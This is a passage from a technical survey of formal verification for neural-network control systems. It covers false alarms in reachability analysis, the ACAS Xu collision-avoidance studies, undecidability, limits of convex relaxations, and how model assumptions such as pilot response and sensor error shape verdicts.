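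| Time horizon | Ratio outside the obstacle | Share of NNV's flagged states that RoVer-CoRe clears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4.1 | 75% |
| 1.0 s | 3.7 | 73% |
| 1.5 s | 3.7 | 73% |
| 2.0 s | 3.8 | 74% |
| 2.5 s | 3.6 | 72% |

Most of the growth in the ratio that Lin and colleagues report comes from the obstacle's fixed volume, which makes up a much smaller share of both sets at long horizons than at short ones. They attribute the growth to the wrapping effect, and the surplus does grow, from about 24 units to 250, but the ratio outside the obstacle hardly changes.

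The figure of roughly three in four is the closest to a false-alarm rate in any of these studies. It applies to one rover, one obstacle and one way of running NNV, and it counts every position and heading equally. Lin and colleagues also tried a more precise NNV setting that avoids the box after each step. This lowered the volume ratio at one second from 2.38 to 2.04, but the number of sets grew exponentially, which made longer horizons intractable.

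The comparison was also run by RoVer-CoRe's developers, who may know their own program's best settings better than NNV's. In addition, RoVer-CoRe's volume only approximates the exact one. Its loose bounds on the network's commands make its set too large, which would make NNV's true surplus larger than the one measured. Its grid also introduces discretisation error, which can make the volume too large or too small.

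Another way to measure the gap is to compare the disturbance a system is proven to tolerate with the disturbance it tolerates in simulation. In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) studied a car in a valley whose engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it must rock back and forth to gain speed. A disturbance of up to w changes the engine's push, which is otherwise −1, 0 or 1. Their reachability analysis proved that the car always reaches the top if w is at most 0.25. In simulations where the disturbance always opposed the engine, the car reached the top for every w below 0.5.

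If those simulations are right, the analysis gives a false alarm over half the range the car can tolerate. Julian and Kochenderfer attribute the gap partly to over-approximation error and expect smaller cells to reduce it. However, they simulated only 10,000 random starts at each level, and a disturbance that always opposes the engine isn't necessarily the most harmful one, so some of the alarms between 0.25 and 0.5 could be real.

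### Aircraft collision avoidance: from open cases to real collisions

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it advises the aircraft to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or reports that there is no conflict. The original design looks up each advisory in tables that take up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to imitate the tables, and together the networks take up about 3 megabytes.

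These networks became a standard test for verifiers, usually without modeling the aircraft's motion. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) still includes 186 checks of their individual outputs. Even these simpler checks can be inconclusive. In *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023), an over-approximate analysis verified only some of the networks. For one property, the exact analysis reached its 48-hour time limit on three networks.

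An advisory can satisfy such a check and still lead to a collision later, so several groups analysed the closed loop.

#### A proof with narrow assumptions

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, did not analyse the ACAS Xu networks themselves. They built a simpler system inspired by them, HorizontalCAS, with 40 smaller networks and fixed speeds of 200 ft/s for the equipped aircraft and 185 ft/s for the intruder. Their method divides all possible encounters into 74.1 million cells and works as follows:

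1. For each cell, a network verifier finds every advisory that the networks could give somewhere in it.
2. The analysis assumes that any of these advisories could occur anywhere in the cell, and bounds where the aircraft could be one second later.
3. It marks every cell that this region touches as reachable.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it marks a collision cell or the set of reachable cells stops changing.

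Step 1 alone took 227 hours of processor time. The analysis proved that the two aircraft would always stay at least 1,046 feet apart if one followed each advised turn exactly and the other, the intruder, flew straight. The unsafe event, a near mid-air collision, is a separation of less than 500 feet.

When the turn rates could vary slightly, the computed set included a collision, but Julian and Kochenderfer couldn't tell whether the aircraft could really collide. They retrained the networks to warn earlier and proved the new system safe with turn rates that varied by up to 0.2 degrees per second. As with any retraining, this did not show whether the alarm about the old networks was false.

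They also tried giving both aircraft the same speed, and again could not prove safety. They attributed this failure to over-approximation error, which let the computed intruder come closer than a real one could. They built the analysis, so their judgement is informed, but they did not support it with a tighter proof.

#### Nine-tenths of the starts proved safe

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) analysed the five actual ACAS Xu networks that apply when both aircraft are at the same altitude. The equipped aircraft flew at 700 ft/s and the intruder at 600 ft/s. Each run began when the intruder came within 8,000 feet of the equipped aircraft and covered 20 seconds. Unlike the HorizontalCAS study, the analysis also covered the moments between advisories.

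Clavière and colleagues divided the circle into 629 arcs and the intruder's possible headings into 316 ranges, which made 198,764 starting cells. If the analysis could not prove a cell safe, it halved the cell along three dimensions and analyzed the eight parts separately. It could repeat this split once, so one cell could become up to 64 pieces.

After about 12 days, the analysis had proved 90.3 per cent of the starting states safe. It proved only about 75 per cent safe when the intruder approached from the front left or front right, and between 85 and 100 per cent when it approached from other directions. These percentages count starting states rather than whole cells, because the analysis could prove only part of a cell safe.

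The other 9.7 per cent stayed undecided. Clavière and colleagues left the search for collisions in this share to future work, so their results do not show how much of it is false alarm. They suggest that the low figures for intruders from the left and right may point to weaknesses in the controller, but the same pattern could appear if those encounters were merely harder to bound. They also propose that an aircraft switch to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in an unproved state, which does not require knowing whether the alarm is false.

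#### Real collisions

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove the system safe for all its permitted speeds and found collisions instead. They began with a slightly altered version of the system that rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the networks receive them. A program can then run a network once for each grid value instead of over-approximating it.

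Bak and Tran's analysis starts from the collision states and works backwards. At each step it computes where the aircraft were one second earlier and keeps only the states where the networks would have given the advisory in question. If it reaches a state where the aircraft are still out of range of each other, the rounded system has an unsafe run. Bak and Tran then replay that run with the original networks, without rounding.

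They usually found a collision in less than a minute, and replaying the runs also produced collisions. In one, the equipped aircraft is slow and turns as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but cannot get out of the way in time. In another, the equipped aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turn it back into danger. These collisions happen even though the model assumes perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight.

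Bak and Tran next restricted the speed of the equipped aircraft. Between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes. Between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, the rounded system was unsafe, and they made the grid finer until they found a run, at 964.1 ft/s, that also ended in a collision when they used the original networks. A spurious run on a coarse grid would not have shown that this speed range was safe, because a finer grid could still reveal a real collision nearby.

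The safety proof for the higher speeds covers only the rounded system, which can give different advisories from the original, and it checks for collisions only once a second. Bak and Tran state that safety of the rounded system does not imply safety of the original.

They also applied their method to the fixed speeds from the HorizontalCAS study. Using the larger ACAS Xu networks, they proved the rounded system safe in 61 seconds. This result does not settle the open HorizontalCAS cases, which involved other networks and allowed the turn rates to vary.

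These collisions also do not show whether the 9.7 per cent of starts that Clavière and colleagues left undecided are unsafe. Those starts had fixed speeds, with the equipped aircraft faster than the intruder, and a much shorter detection range. The collisions prove that the networks are unsafe somewhere in their full operating range, but not that any particular undecided start leads to a collision.

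#### Later work

Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues also evaluate the networks in the closed loop in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (2023) proposes the system as a benchmark, with specific properties and results for randomly generated test cases. This benchmark is not among the 12 problems in the 2026 competition, which uses a vertical collision-avoidance system with simplified assumptions about the pilot.

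*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) analyses networks for vertical collision avoidance without a time limit. It reports an unsafe advisory in which a network tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then to descend at the same rate. None of these works resolves the starting states that the 2020 study left undecided.

### Why the settled cases are a biased sample

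In the competition, all three alarms that were settled turned out to be false, but in the aircraft studies, the search through the full range of ACAS Xu speeds found real collisions. Several kinds of selection can produce such a difference.

CORA simulates random runs first, and CROWN-Reach also searches for violations, so they catch the violations that are easy to find before any result counts as inconclusive. In the 2026 results, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach made 18 attempts on the seven unsafe variants, and every attempt ended with a violation. This left no unsafe variant with an inconclusive result that could later prove to be a real danger.

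The quality of the search for unsafe systems can greatly change the share of inconclusive overlaps that are false alarms, even when the verifier and the systems stay the same. Suppose a verifier's computed sets overlap the unsafe region for 100 systems, of which 50 are unsafe. If a good search finds 45 of the unsafe systems, 55 cases remain inconclusive, and 50 of those (91 per cent) are false alarms. If a poor search finds only 10, 90 cases remain inconclusive, and 50 of those (56 per cent) are false alarms.

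Random search is a poor way to find collisions in ACAS Xu. Bak and Tran also ran batches of 1.5 million random simulations. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, each batch produced about 17 collisions, or one in 88,000 runs. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and were converging, a batch produced 0.07 collisions on average, or about one in 21 million runs. A team that ran a few thousand simulations of either kind would probably see no collisions, and would describe an inconclusive result the same way as the docking problem, as one where simulations look safe.

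The choice of problems also matters, because competition organisers need ones that the tools have some chance of solving. The controllers in the 2026 competition have at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons. Sasaki and colleagues say that choosing the problems involved compromises that may favour some tools. Developers also adjust their settings for each problem, and have had at least two years to do so. Several expert teams try to remove a false alarm on one of these problems, which rarely happens in an ordinary engineering project.

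Some false alarms are also easier to confirm, because proving a system safe takes less precision when its exact reachable set stays far from the unsafe set. Safe systems with wide margins are therefore counted as false alarms sooner than those with narrow margins, so the settled cases make proofs look easier than they are.

Three false alarms out of three would be weak evidence even without these biases. If the three cases were a random sample, a true false-alarm rate of 37 per cent would produce that result about one time in twenty. The count also has to leave out the cases that nobody has settled, which include the docking problem, the full CartPole problem and the undecided ACAS Xu starts. These may be safe but hard to prove safe, unsafe with rare violations, or a mixture of the two.

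## Can more computation settle every inconclusive result?

More computation often helps, but it cannot settle every inconclusive result. A given method can fail to prove a true statement however long it runs, and for some classes of system no algorithm can decide every case. Where a proof is possible, the amount of computation it needs depends heavily on the margin, which is the distance between what the system does and what the specification forbids.

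### The cost of a small margin

The function x(1 − x) never exceeds 0.25 on [0, 1], although interval arithmetic on the undivided range gives an upper bound of 1. Suppose a verifier cuts the range into n equal pieces, with n even. On the piece from i/n to (i + 1)/n, the largest x is (i + 1)/n and the largest 1 − x is 1 − i/n, so the upper bound is

(i + 1)(n − i)/n².

The two pieces next to x = 1/2 have the largest bound, 1/4 + 1/(2n). Branch and bound needs fewer pieces because the true values away from the middle lie well below the limit.

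| Statement to prove | Margin | Equal pieces | Pieces with branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.26 | 0.01 | 50 | 18 |
| At most 0.2501 | 0.0001 | 5,000 | 232 |
| At most 0.25 | 0 | Never proved | Never proved |

Making the margin 100 times smaller takes 100 times as many equal pieces, or about 13 times as many with branch and bound. With d variables, equal splitting can need 100ᵈ times as many pieces.

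The last statement is true, but the verifier would keep splitting forever, because any piece that touches x = 1/2 has an upper bound above 0.25, however narrow it is. Interval arithmetic can prove the same statement in one step if someone first rewrites the function as 1/4 − (x − 1/2)². The difficulty here comes from the method, though for other problems it comes from the question itself.

### Questions that no algorithm can decide

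A problem is *decidable* if a single algorithm gives the right answer in finite time for every case. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (1998), Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues looked for the boundary between decidable and undecidable reachability problems. A *hybrid automaton* is a model that switches between modes. In one of their examples, the water level in a tank falls at 2 to 4 cm per second or rises at 1 to 3 cm per second, depending on a valve's position.

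In models of this kind, every rate and every switching condition is given by fixed intervals. Henzinger and colleagues proved that reachability is decidable for them, even over unlimited time, under two conditions:

- Whenever a variable's permitted rates change, the model resets the variable to a new value.
- The model never compares two variables that have different permitted rates.

An ordinary tank breaks the resetting condition, because the water level stays the same when the valve turns. Dropping either condition makes reachability undecidable. Adding a single stopwatch to a model with ordinary clocks is enough to make it undecidable. A stopwatch is a variable that runs in some modes and pauses in others, such as a record of the total time a heater has been on. The proof uses such models to simulate a simple computer with two counters, and no algorithm can tell for every such computer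 whether it halts.

Undecidability means no single algorithm can decide every system in the class, but a verifier may still settle the question for a particular tank in a second. A time limit makes the problem decidable for stopwatch models, but *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and colleagues, 2014) points out that reachability remains undecidable for simple hybrid automata even with limits on time and on the number of switches.

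Systems that never switch can be just as hard to verify. According to *Differential Equations as Fixpoints and Games* (2025), many safety and reachability properties of polynomial differential equations are not even *semidecidable*, which means no algorithm is guaranteed to eventually confirm every property that holds.

### Decidable problems that take too long

Verifying a ReLU network on its own is a decidable problem. If N neurons are undecided, there are at most 2ᴺ combinations of on and off, and the network is linear in each one, so a solver can check them all. But the problem is NP-complete, and every known complete method can take exponential time. Thirty undecided neurons allow up to about a billion combinations, and 300 allow up to about 10⁹⁰. The robot's controller has 128 hidden neurons, so analysing all thirty rounds of commands together could involve up to 3,840 undecided neurons.

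Good solvers skip most combinations, but how many they can skip depends on the network. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used a complete solver with a one-hour time limit to check whether small pixel changes could make networks misread handwritten digits. For a normally trained network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and pixel changes of up to 0.05, the solver left about 41 per cent of the images undecided. For a network of the same size trained to be easy to verify, the solver decided every image, even with changes of up to 0.4.

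Nonlinear motion in a closed loop adds another difficulty because it cannot be divided into finitely many linear cases. Akinwande and colleagues first enclose the motion between piecewise linear surfaces built on a grid. Their program then splits neurons and grid cells together. Splitting can tighten the bounds only as far as those surfaces, so removing the remaining error would require new surfaces on a finer grid.

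### Bounds that remain loose

#### Intervals and three points

Suppose a network should give a positive output for every input less than 1 away from 0, and a negative output for every input less than 1 away from −2 or 2. The function 1 − |x| does this, and two hidden neurons can compute it as

1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

On [−0.9, 0.9], the lowest true output is 0.1, but the interval bound is 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the proof fails.

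Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that no feed-forward ReLU network of any size can pass this test completely. They showed that whenever two inputs give the same output, there is an interval strictly between them whose computed bound also contains that output. Here the output has to change sign at −1 and at 1, so it is zero at both. Some interval between them therefore has a computed bound that includes zero, even though every true output on it is positive.

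The theorem assumes that the analysis covers each interval in one pass. Cutting [−0.9, 0.9] at 0 and analyzing each half separately gives the exact lower bound of 0.1. The theorem also requires a proof for every distance below 1, so it no longer applies if a designer accepts a slightly smaller distance. Earlier work that Mirman and colleagues cite shows that interval analysis can work well on suitably constructed networks.

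Networks with one hidden layer face a stronger limit. Suppose the inputs are spaced 2 apart, the output must alternate in sign from one input to the next, and the proof must cover a distance α around each input. If there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 inputs, interval analysis cannot verify any such network. For α = 0.5, this limit applies from nine inputs onward, even though gaps of width 1 separate the intervals around them.

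Linear bounds prove the property for 1 − |x| without splitting, because they give the exact maximum of |x|. More generally, *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) finds no fundamental limit of this kind for tighter relaxations when the function has only one input.

#### The convex relaxation barrier

With two inputs, linear bounds can fail too. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

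with both inputs between −1 and 1. The true maximum is 2. The input to each neuron ranges from −2 to 2, so its upper line is half that input plus 1. Adding the two lines gives x₁ + 2, which reaches 3. If the limit is 2.5, this is a false alarm, and adjusting the slope α doesn't help because α affects only the lower lines.

Salman and colleagues proved that a family of methods shares a limit, the *convex relaxation barrier*. These methods start from a convex set of inputs and approximate each layer separately, replacing its activation functions with a convex region. They construct that region from a separate interval for each neuron's input. None of these methods, which include CROWN and zonotope methods for networks, can give a tighter bound than the best relaxation of this type.

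Salman and colleagues then computed that best relaxation in experiments that took more than 22 years of processor time. The table shows three of their results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

| Training | Largest pixel change | Proved by complete solver | Proved by best relaxation | Wrong answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 51% | 34% | 20% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 66% | 38% | 16% |
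| For easy verification | 0.1 | 86% | 83% | 14% |

For the network trained on attacked images, the complete solver proved 27 percentage points more of the images safe than the best relaxation did. At least 27 per cent of all the images are therefore confirmed false alarms, and more computation within this family of relaxations would not remove them. A faster method from the same family proved 29 per cent safe, so finding the best relaxation gained only about ten points.

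#### Getting past the barrier

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still treats one neuron at a time, but uses the ranges of all the separate inputs to its weighted sum. In the two-input example, this adds the bounds

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂.

Their sum is 2, the exact maximum.

Other methods bound several neurons jointly, which takes longer. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) does this only for neurons whose separate bounds seem too loose. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) shows that even joint bounds remain incomplete, whatever resources they use, unless the verifier also splits the problem or rewrites the network in an equivalent form.

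Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, use a tighter relaxation that tracks products of neuron values. They write the input to each neuron as a positive part minus a negative part, both at least zero. The product of the two parts is zero because at most one can be nonzero. The relaxation replaces all such products with unknown entries in a matrix. An older method requires this matrix to be positive semidefinite, a condition that every matrix of actual products meets. The new one also requires every entry to be at least zero, which excludes more impossible combinations.

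On a small test network with ten hidden neurons, their program found the exact answer in 95 per cent of queries. On a wider set of small random networks, the relaxation was exact in all but two cases. A standard solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 layers of 11 neurons, so Zhang and colleagues use a faster search that may stop at a local optimum. The search result is a valid bound only once a further calculation certifies it, and that calculation does not yet scale to large networks. Nobody knows whether the relaxation is often exact for large trained networks.

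### When a margin guarantees an answer

If the error shrinks to zero as the pieces shrink, refinement succeeds whenever the margin is positive. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) proves this for a one-step check. Every sufficiently small box around a state passes if the state's successor lies strictly inside the target set, but there is no such guarantee if the successor lies on the set's edge.

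For linear systems, the method of Wetzlinger and colleagues can make the enclosure as tight as the user likes, so it fails only if the reachable set ends exactly at the unsafe boundary. This happens with the rotating square [−1, 1]², whose corner reaches x = √2 at time π/4, if the unsafe states are those with x ≥ √2. The model is then unsafe, so the upper limit never falls below √2. But the lower limit stays below √2 unless a time step ends exactly at π/4, which never happens with steps of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on.

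#### Robust systems

*Robustness* excludes such borderline cases. *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (2023) shows that a system is robust exactly when every statement that one state can reach another is either true, or false by some positive margin ε. An algorithm can then run two searches in parallel, one of which must succeed. The first looks for a run that reaches the state, and the second tries smaller and smaller values of ε until it proves that the system cannot reach the state even with errors of that size at each step.

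The user does not know the margin beforehand and so may be unable to predict how long the computation will take. It can also take exponential time. *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (2026) places the problem in a class at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

Some definitions of robustness do not make verification decidable. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) describes a result by Henzinger and Raskin that major verification problems for hybrid systems remain undecidable under one such definition.

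#### Choosing a tolerance

Gao and colleagues avoid the need to know the margin by letting the user choose a tolerance δ. Their analysis returns one of two answers:

- *Safe*: the model does not enter the unsafe set within the limits on time and switches.
- *δ-unsafe*: the model would enter the unsafe set if its numerical conditions changed by at most δ.

For x(1 − x) and δ = 0.01, the algorithm must answer "safe" when the limit is 0.3, because no output exceeds 0.29. When the limit is 0.25, interval analysis never proves safety, but the input 0.5 gives an output above 0.24, so the analysis can stop and return "δ-unsafe". When the limit is 0.255, both answers are correct and the algorithm may return either.

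This *δ-decision problem* is decidable for almost all functions in realistic models, including trigonometric functions and the solutions of most differential equations. Gao and colleagues argue that a δ-unsafe system should count as unsafe if δ is reasonable, because real systems always face small disturbances. However, a δ-unsafe result does not provide a witness for the original model. The tolerance also applies to the conditions that describe the model's motion and switching, so a small change early in a run may grow before the run nears the unsafe set.

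In *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026) avoid an explicit δ by restricting the logical language so that any claim to be proved uses strict inequalities. The claim x > 0 is robustly true at x = 1, robustly false at x = −1 and undetermined at x = 0. They prove that an algorithm can find a proof of every true reachability statement in this language, even for hybrid systems that run for an unlimited time. This theorem guarantees a proof when a system can robustly reach the unsafe set, but not when the system is safe.

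### Bounding a safety value from both sides

The Hamilton-Jacobi grids described earlier can miss unsafe states between grid points. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *Computing Sound and Accurate Upper and Lower Bounds*, remove this flaw by computing two values for each cell instead of one value for each grid point. Their systems move in discrete steps and have a control input that tries to avoid the unsafe set. A state has a positive safety value if some choice of controls avoids the unsafe set forever, and a value of zero or less otherwise. The method works as follows:

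1. For each cell and control, compute an over-approximation of the next states.
2. Use these to compute a lower and an upper bound on the safety value throughout the cell.
3. If the lower bound is positive, mark the whole cell safe. If the upper bound is zero or less, mark it unsafe.
4. Halve every remaining cell along its longest side and repeat.

Step 2 repeats a calculation that converges but never quite reaches its limit. Stopping can leave the lower bound too high, so Tabbara and colleagues subtract a correction from it. If each repetition discounts future values by a factor of 0.9 and the largest drop in the last repetition was 0.001, the correction is 0.9 × 0.001/(1 − 0.9) = 0.009.

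The new method was tested on a car avoiding an obstacle and an aircraft evading a pursuer, each with three state variables. In both cases, an existing toolbox using a coarse grid classed some states as safe that it classed as unsafe on a finer grid. The new method marked no unsafe cell as safe at any resolution. After more than 20 rounds, its smallest cells lay along the boundary between the safe and unsafe regions, but the number of cells still grew exponentially with the number of rounds.

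The "safe" verdicts hold even if the program considers only some of the available controls, because one successful control is enough, but an "unsafe" verdict requires every available control to fail. Both case studies replaced a continuous range of turning rates with three or five values, so their "unsafe" cells are proved unsafe only for a vehicle limited to those values.

### What "inconclusive after a day" may mean

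Users can judge whether to continue from the verifier's intermediate bounds. For x(1 − x), doubling the number of equal pieces halves the excess over 0.25. If the last attempt used 100 pieces and took a day, a proof of "at most 0.2501" would take about 50 days, though this extrapolation is only an estimate.

If the bound has stopped improving, as it does at 3 in the two-input example, running the same analysis longer will not help, but a different relaxation may settle the question in seconds. If a lower and an upper limit are both converging on the unsafe boundary, the system may touch it exactly, or the margin may be too small for the precision reached so far.

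Sometimes the analysis stops at a depth its users chose. Clavière and colleagues let their program split each ACAS Xu starting cell at most twice. Another round of splitting might prove some of the undecided starts safe, though not any that lead to a collision. It would take up to eight times the work for each undecided piece.

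## Does a real overlap in the model mean that the real system is unsafe?

A real overlap in the model does not necessarily mean that the real system is unsafe, because the model may contain behaviour that the system lacks. Even an exact computation of the reachable set shows only what the model can do. In *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems*, Moggi, Farjudian and colleagues (2017) call discrepancies between a system and its mathematical models unavoidable, and more computation does not reduce them.

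The lane-keeping vehicle from earlier, whose controller moves it from x to 0.9x in each step, can show both gaps. Suppose its starting set is [−1, 1] and positions beyond 0.8 are unsafe after the first step. Plain intervals give [−1.1, 1.1], although the model reaches only [−0.9, 0.9]. A tighter method removes the positions between 0.9 and 1.1. The model does reach the unsafe positions between 0.8 and 0.9, so that overlap disappears only if someone corrects the starting set. If the real vehicle always starts within 0.3 of the centre, it reaches only [−0.27, 0.27].

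### Uncertainty sets that are too wide

A wide starting set is the cautious choice when designers do not know where runs will begin, but it can contain combinations of values that never occur. The violation that JuliaReach found in the competition's airplane problem starts with roll, pitch and yaw all at 1 radian (57 degrees). No reachability tool can determine whether the controller would ever take over an aircraft in that position, because that depends on how the aircraft is flown.

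Bounds on sensor errors raise the same problem at every moment of a run. Lin and colleagues analysed an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline for 20 seconds. A neural network estimates the aircraft's offset and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns the estimates into steering commands. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated runway images, chose bounds that covered a given share of them, and computed whether any sequence of errors within those bounds could drive the aircraft off the runway.

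The analysis found the aircraft safe with bounds that covered 99.68 per cent of the observed errors, but unsafe with bounds that covered 99.7 per cent. The formula is simple enough for the analysis to treat it exactly, so apart from the grid's own error, the overlap at 99.7 per cent is real in the model.

Any run that leaves the runway under the wider bounds must contain at least one error outside the narrower ones. Such errors are rare, but the model allows them at every instant, always in the most harmful direction. If errors in successive images were independent, twenty in a row, each with a probability of 0.3 per cent, would have a probability of about 3·10⁻⁵¹. But images taken a second apart show nearly the same runway, so a worn line or low sun that causes a large error once will probably cause another. The real risk therefore lies between the model's worst case and what independence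 would imply. To judge the alarm, one would need to know how long large errors last.

Lin and colleagues remark that error bounds can always be made large enough to contain every error the system meets in use, though this makes the analysis more conservative. Wide bounds never make a safety proof wrong, but wide enough bounds can make a good controller unsafe in the model, which makes an alarm harder to interpret.

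Error bounds that depend on circumstances are tighter than constant ones. In another of their examples, a rover's position error grows by up to 0.1 metres for every second it drives without headlights. A constant bound of 0.5 metres would cover the first five seconds, but after one second it would be five times as wide as necessary.

The bounds also treat the two estimates as unrelated, although both come from the same image. The taxiing controller adds 0.013 times the offset in metres to 0.44 times the heading in radians, and steers against the total. Suppose the errors can reach 1 metre and 0.03 radians. With separate bounds, the total can be wrong by 0.013 + 0.0132, or about 0.026. If the network's two errors always had opposite signs and grew in proportion, they would almost cancel, leaving an error of at most 0.0002. The model would then allow steering errors over a hundred times larger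 than any the aircraft makes. This is the dependency problem again, but here the model itself omits the relation between the errors, so even a method that tracks dependencies perfectly cannot recover it.

### Which pilot does the model describe?

In VerticalCAS, the competition's vertical collision-avoidance problem, the verification result depends on a single assumption about the pilot. An intruder flies level, between 129 and 133 feet below an aircraft that is descending towards its altitude. Every second, neural networks issue an advisory such as "do not descend", and the pilot responds by accelerating up or down. The vertical gap must stay above 100 feet for the next ten seconds.

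When the advisory is to climb or not to descend, the pilot may accelerate upwards at 8.05, 9.39 or 10.73 ft/s². Some tools cannot handle all these choices together, so the rules let them assume that the pilot always picks the middle value or always picks the worst. Sasaki and colleagues report that, at an initial climb rate of −22.5 ft/s, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the system safe with the middle acceleration, but CORA and CROWN-Reach found a violation with the worst one.

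The motion is simple enough to follow by hand. If the aircraft descends at speed d and accelerates upwards at a, the gap shrinks by d − a/2 in one second and the descent speed falls to d − a. Suppose the networks tell the pilot not to descend from the first second on, an assumption that reproduces all eight of CORA's verdicts for this problem (four initial climb rates with two pilots each). Starting from a gap of 129 feet, the worst choice is the gentlest one:

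| Time | Gap with middle acceleration | Gap with gentlest acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 129.0 ft | 129.0 ft |
| 1 s | 111.2 ft | 110.5 ft |
| 2 s | 102.8 ft | 100.1 ft |
| 3 s | 103.8 ft | 97.7 ft |

The specification requires safety for every permitted choice, so the model as written is unsafe. The proof for the middle acceleration covers only one way of flying. Even a pilot who doesn't always pick the worst option can break the limit by starting gently and then reacting firmly. After two gentle seconds, the gap is 100.1 feet and the aircraft is still descending at 6.4 ft/s, so even the hardest permitted pull in the third second lets the gap shrink to 99.1 feet.

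Both pilots react unrealistically fast, however. If the pilot needs one second to react, the gap shrinks to 106.5 feet before the pilot responds, and one second later it is at most 89.4 feet. The same delay also breaks the limit at a climb rate of −19.5 ft/s. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the system safe at that rate with either pilot, but their proofs hold only if the pilot responds immediately.

The unsafe set is also an assumption. A near mid-air collision requires the aircraft to be within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, but the competition's rule checks only the vertical gap. The violation in the table happens 22 seconds before the two aircraft lose their horizontal separation. At the time of the violation, one aircraft is already climbing away from the other at 1.65 ft/s. If it just kept that rate, the vertical gap would be about 134 feet when the two crossed, so the run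 breaks the rule without being a near mid-air collision.

So the worst-case verdict is correct for the specification, but neither verdict shows what would happen in real flight. Showing that would require recordings of how quickly and strongly pilots respond, and an unsafe set that matches the event people want to prevent.

### One pendulum, two verdicts

Assumptions about the controller's timing can have the same effect. In the competition's single-pendulum problem, a network must bring a leaning rod to within 1 radian of upright by 0.5 seconds and keep it there until 1 second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that it does so when it issues a new command every 0.05 seconds. immrax instead assumes continuous feedback, and under that assumption a simulated run from the upper corner of the starting set is still outside the permitted range at 0.5 seconds.

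Both models use the same network, pendulum and limits, and each verdict can be right about its own model. Digital controllers update at intervals, so the sampled model is closer to most real controllers, provided that they also update every 0.05 seconds. Installing a faster processor to improve control by shortening that interval would bring the system closer to the model that fails.

### When the model leaves something out

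A safety proof for a model does not cover the real system if the system does something the model omits. *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks* (2023) includes a hardware test where this happened. The researchers used a robot simulator to compute reachable sets that avoided the obstacles, with a probabilistic guarantee. In ordinary runs, the real robot stayed inside those sets, apart from small deviations. When its wheels were oily, a condition the simulator did not model, the robot left the sets and hit an obstacle.

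Some omissions are harder to notice. JuliaReach's proof for the competition's car treats the disturbance on its acceleration as an unknown constant, so it does not cover a disturbance that varies during the drive. This probably matters little, since a disturbance of 0.0001 changes the speed by at most 0.001 over ten seconds if the controller doesn't react. With a larger disturbance, a proof that assumes it is constant could miss a violation.

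Even the usual definition of "reachable" can omit real states. Moggi and colleagues discuss a bouncing ball that loses speed at each impact. Suppose gravity is 1, the ball leaves the ground at speed 1 and each bounce halves its speed. Its flights last 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, which adds up to 4, so the ball comes to rest after 4 units of time and infinitely many bounces. The usual definition counts only states that the model reaches in finitely many transitions, so it leaves out the ball at rest. Moggi and colleagues propose a wider definition that includes such limits.

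### Reachset conformance

Engineers can test a model against recordings of the real system. A model is *reachset-conformant* if its reachable set contains every output the system can produce, at every time step and for every permitted starting state and sequence of commands. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), this condition is necessary and sufficient for safety properties to carry over from the model to the system.

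Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, build such models roughly as follows:

1. Take an ordinary model that predicts a single run.
2. Add bounded unknowns where the model may be wrong, such as a sensor offset or a drifting friction coefficient.
3. Record runs of the real system, with their starts, commands and measurements.
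4. Find the smallest bounds on the unknowns for which every measurement lies inside the model's reachable set at its time step.
5. Check the result on recordings that played no part in step 4.

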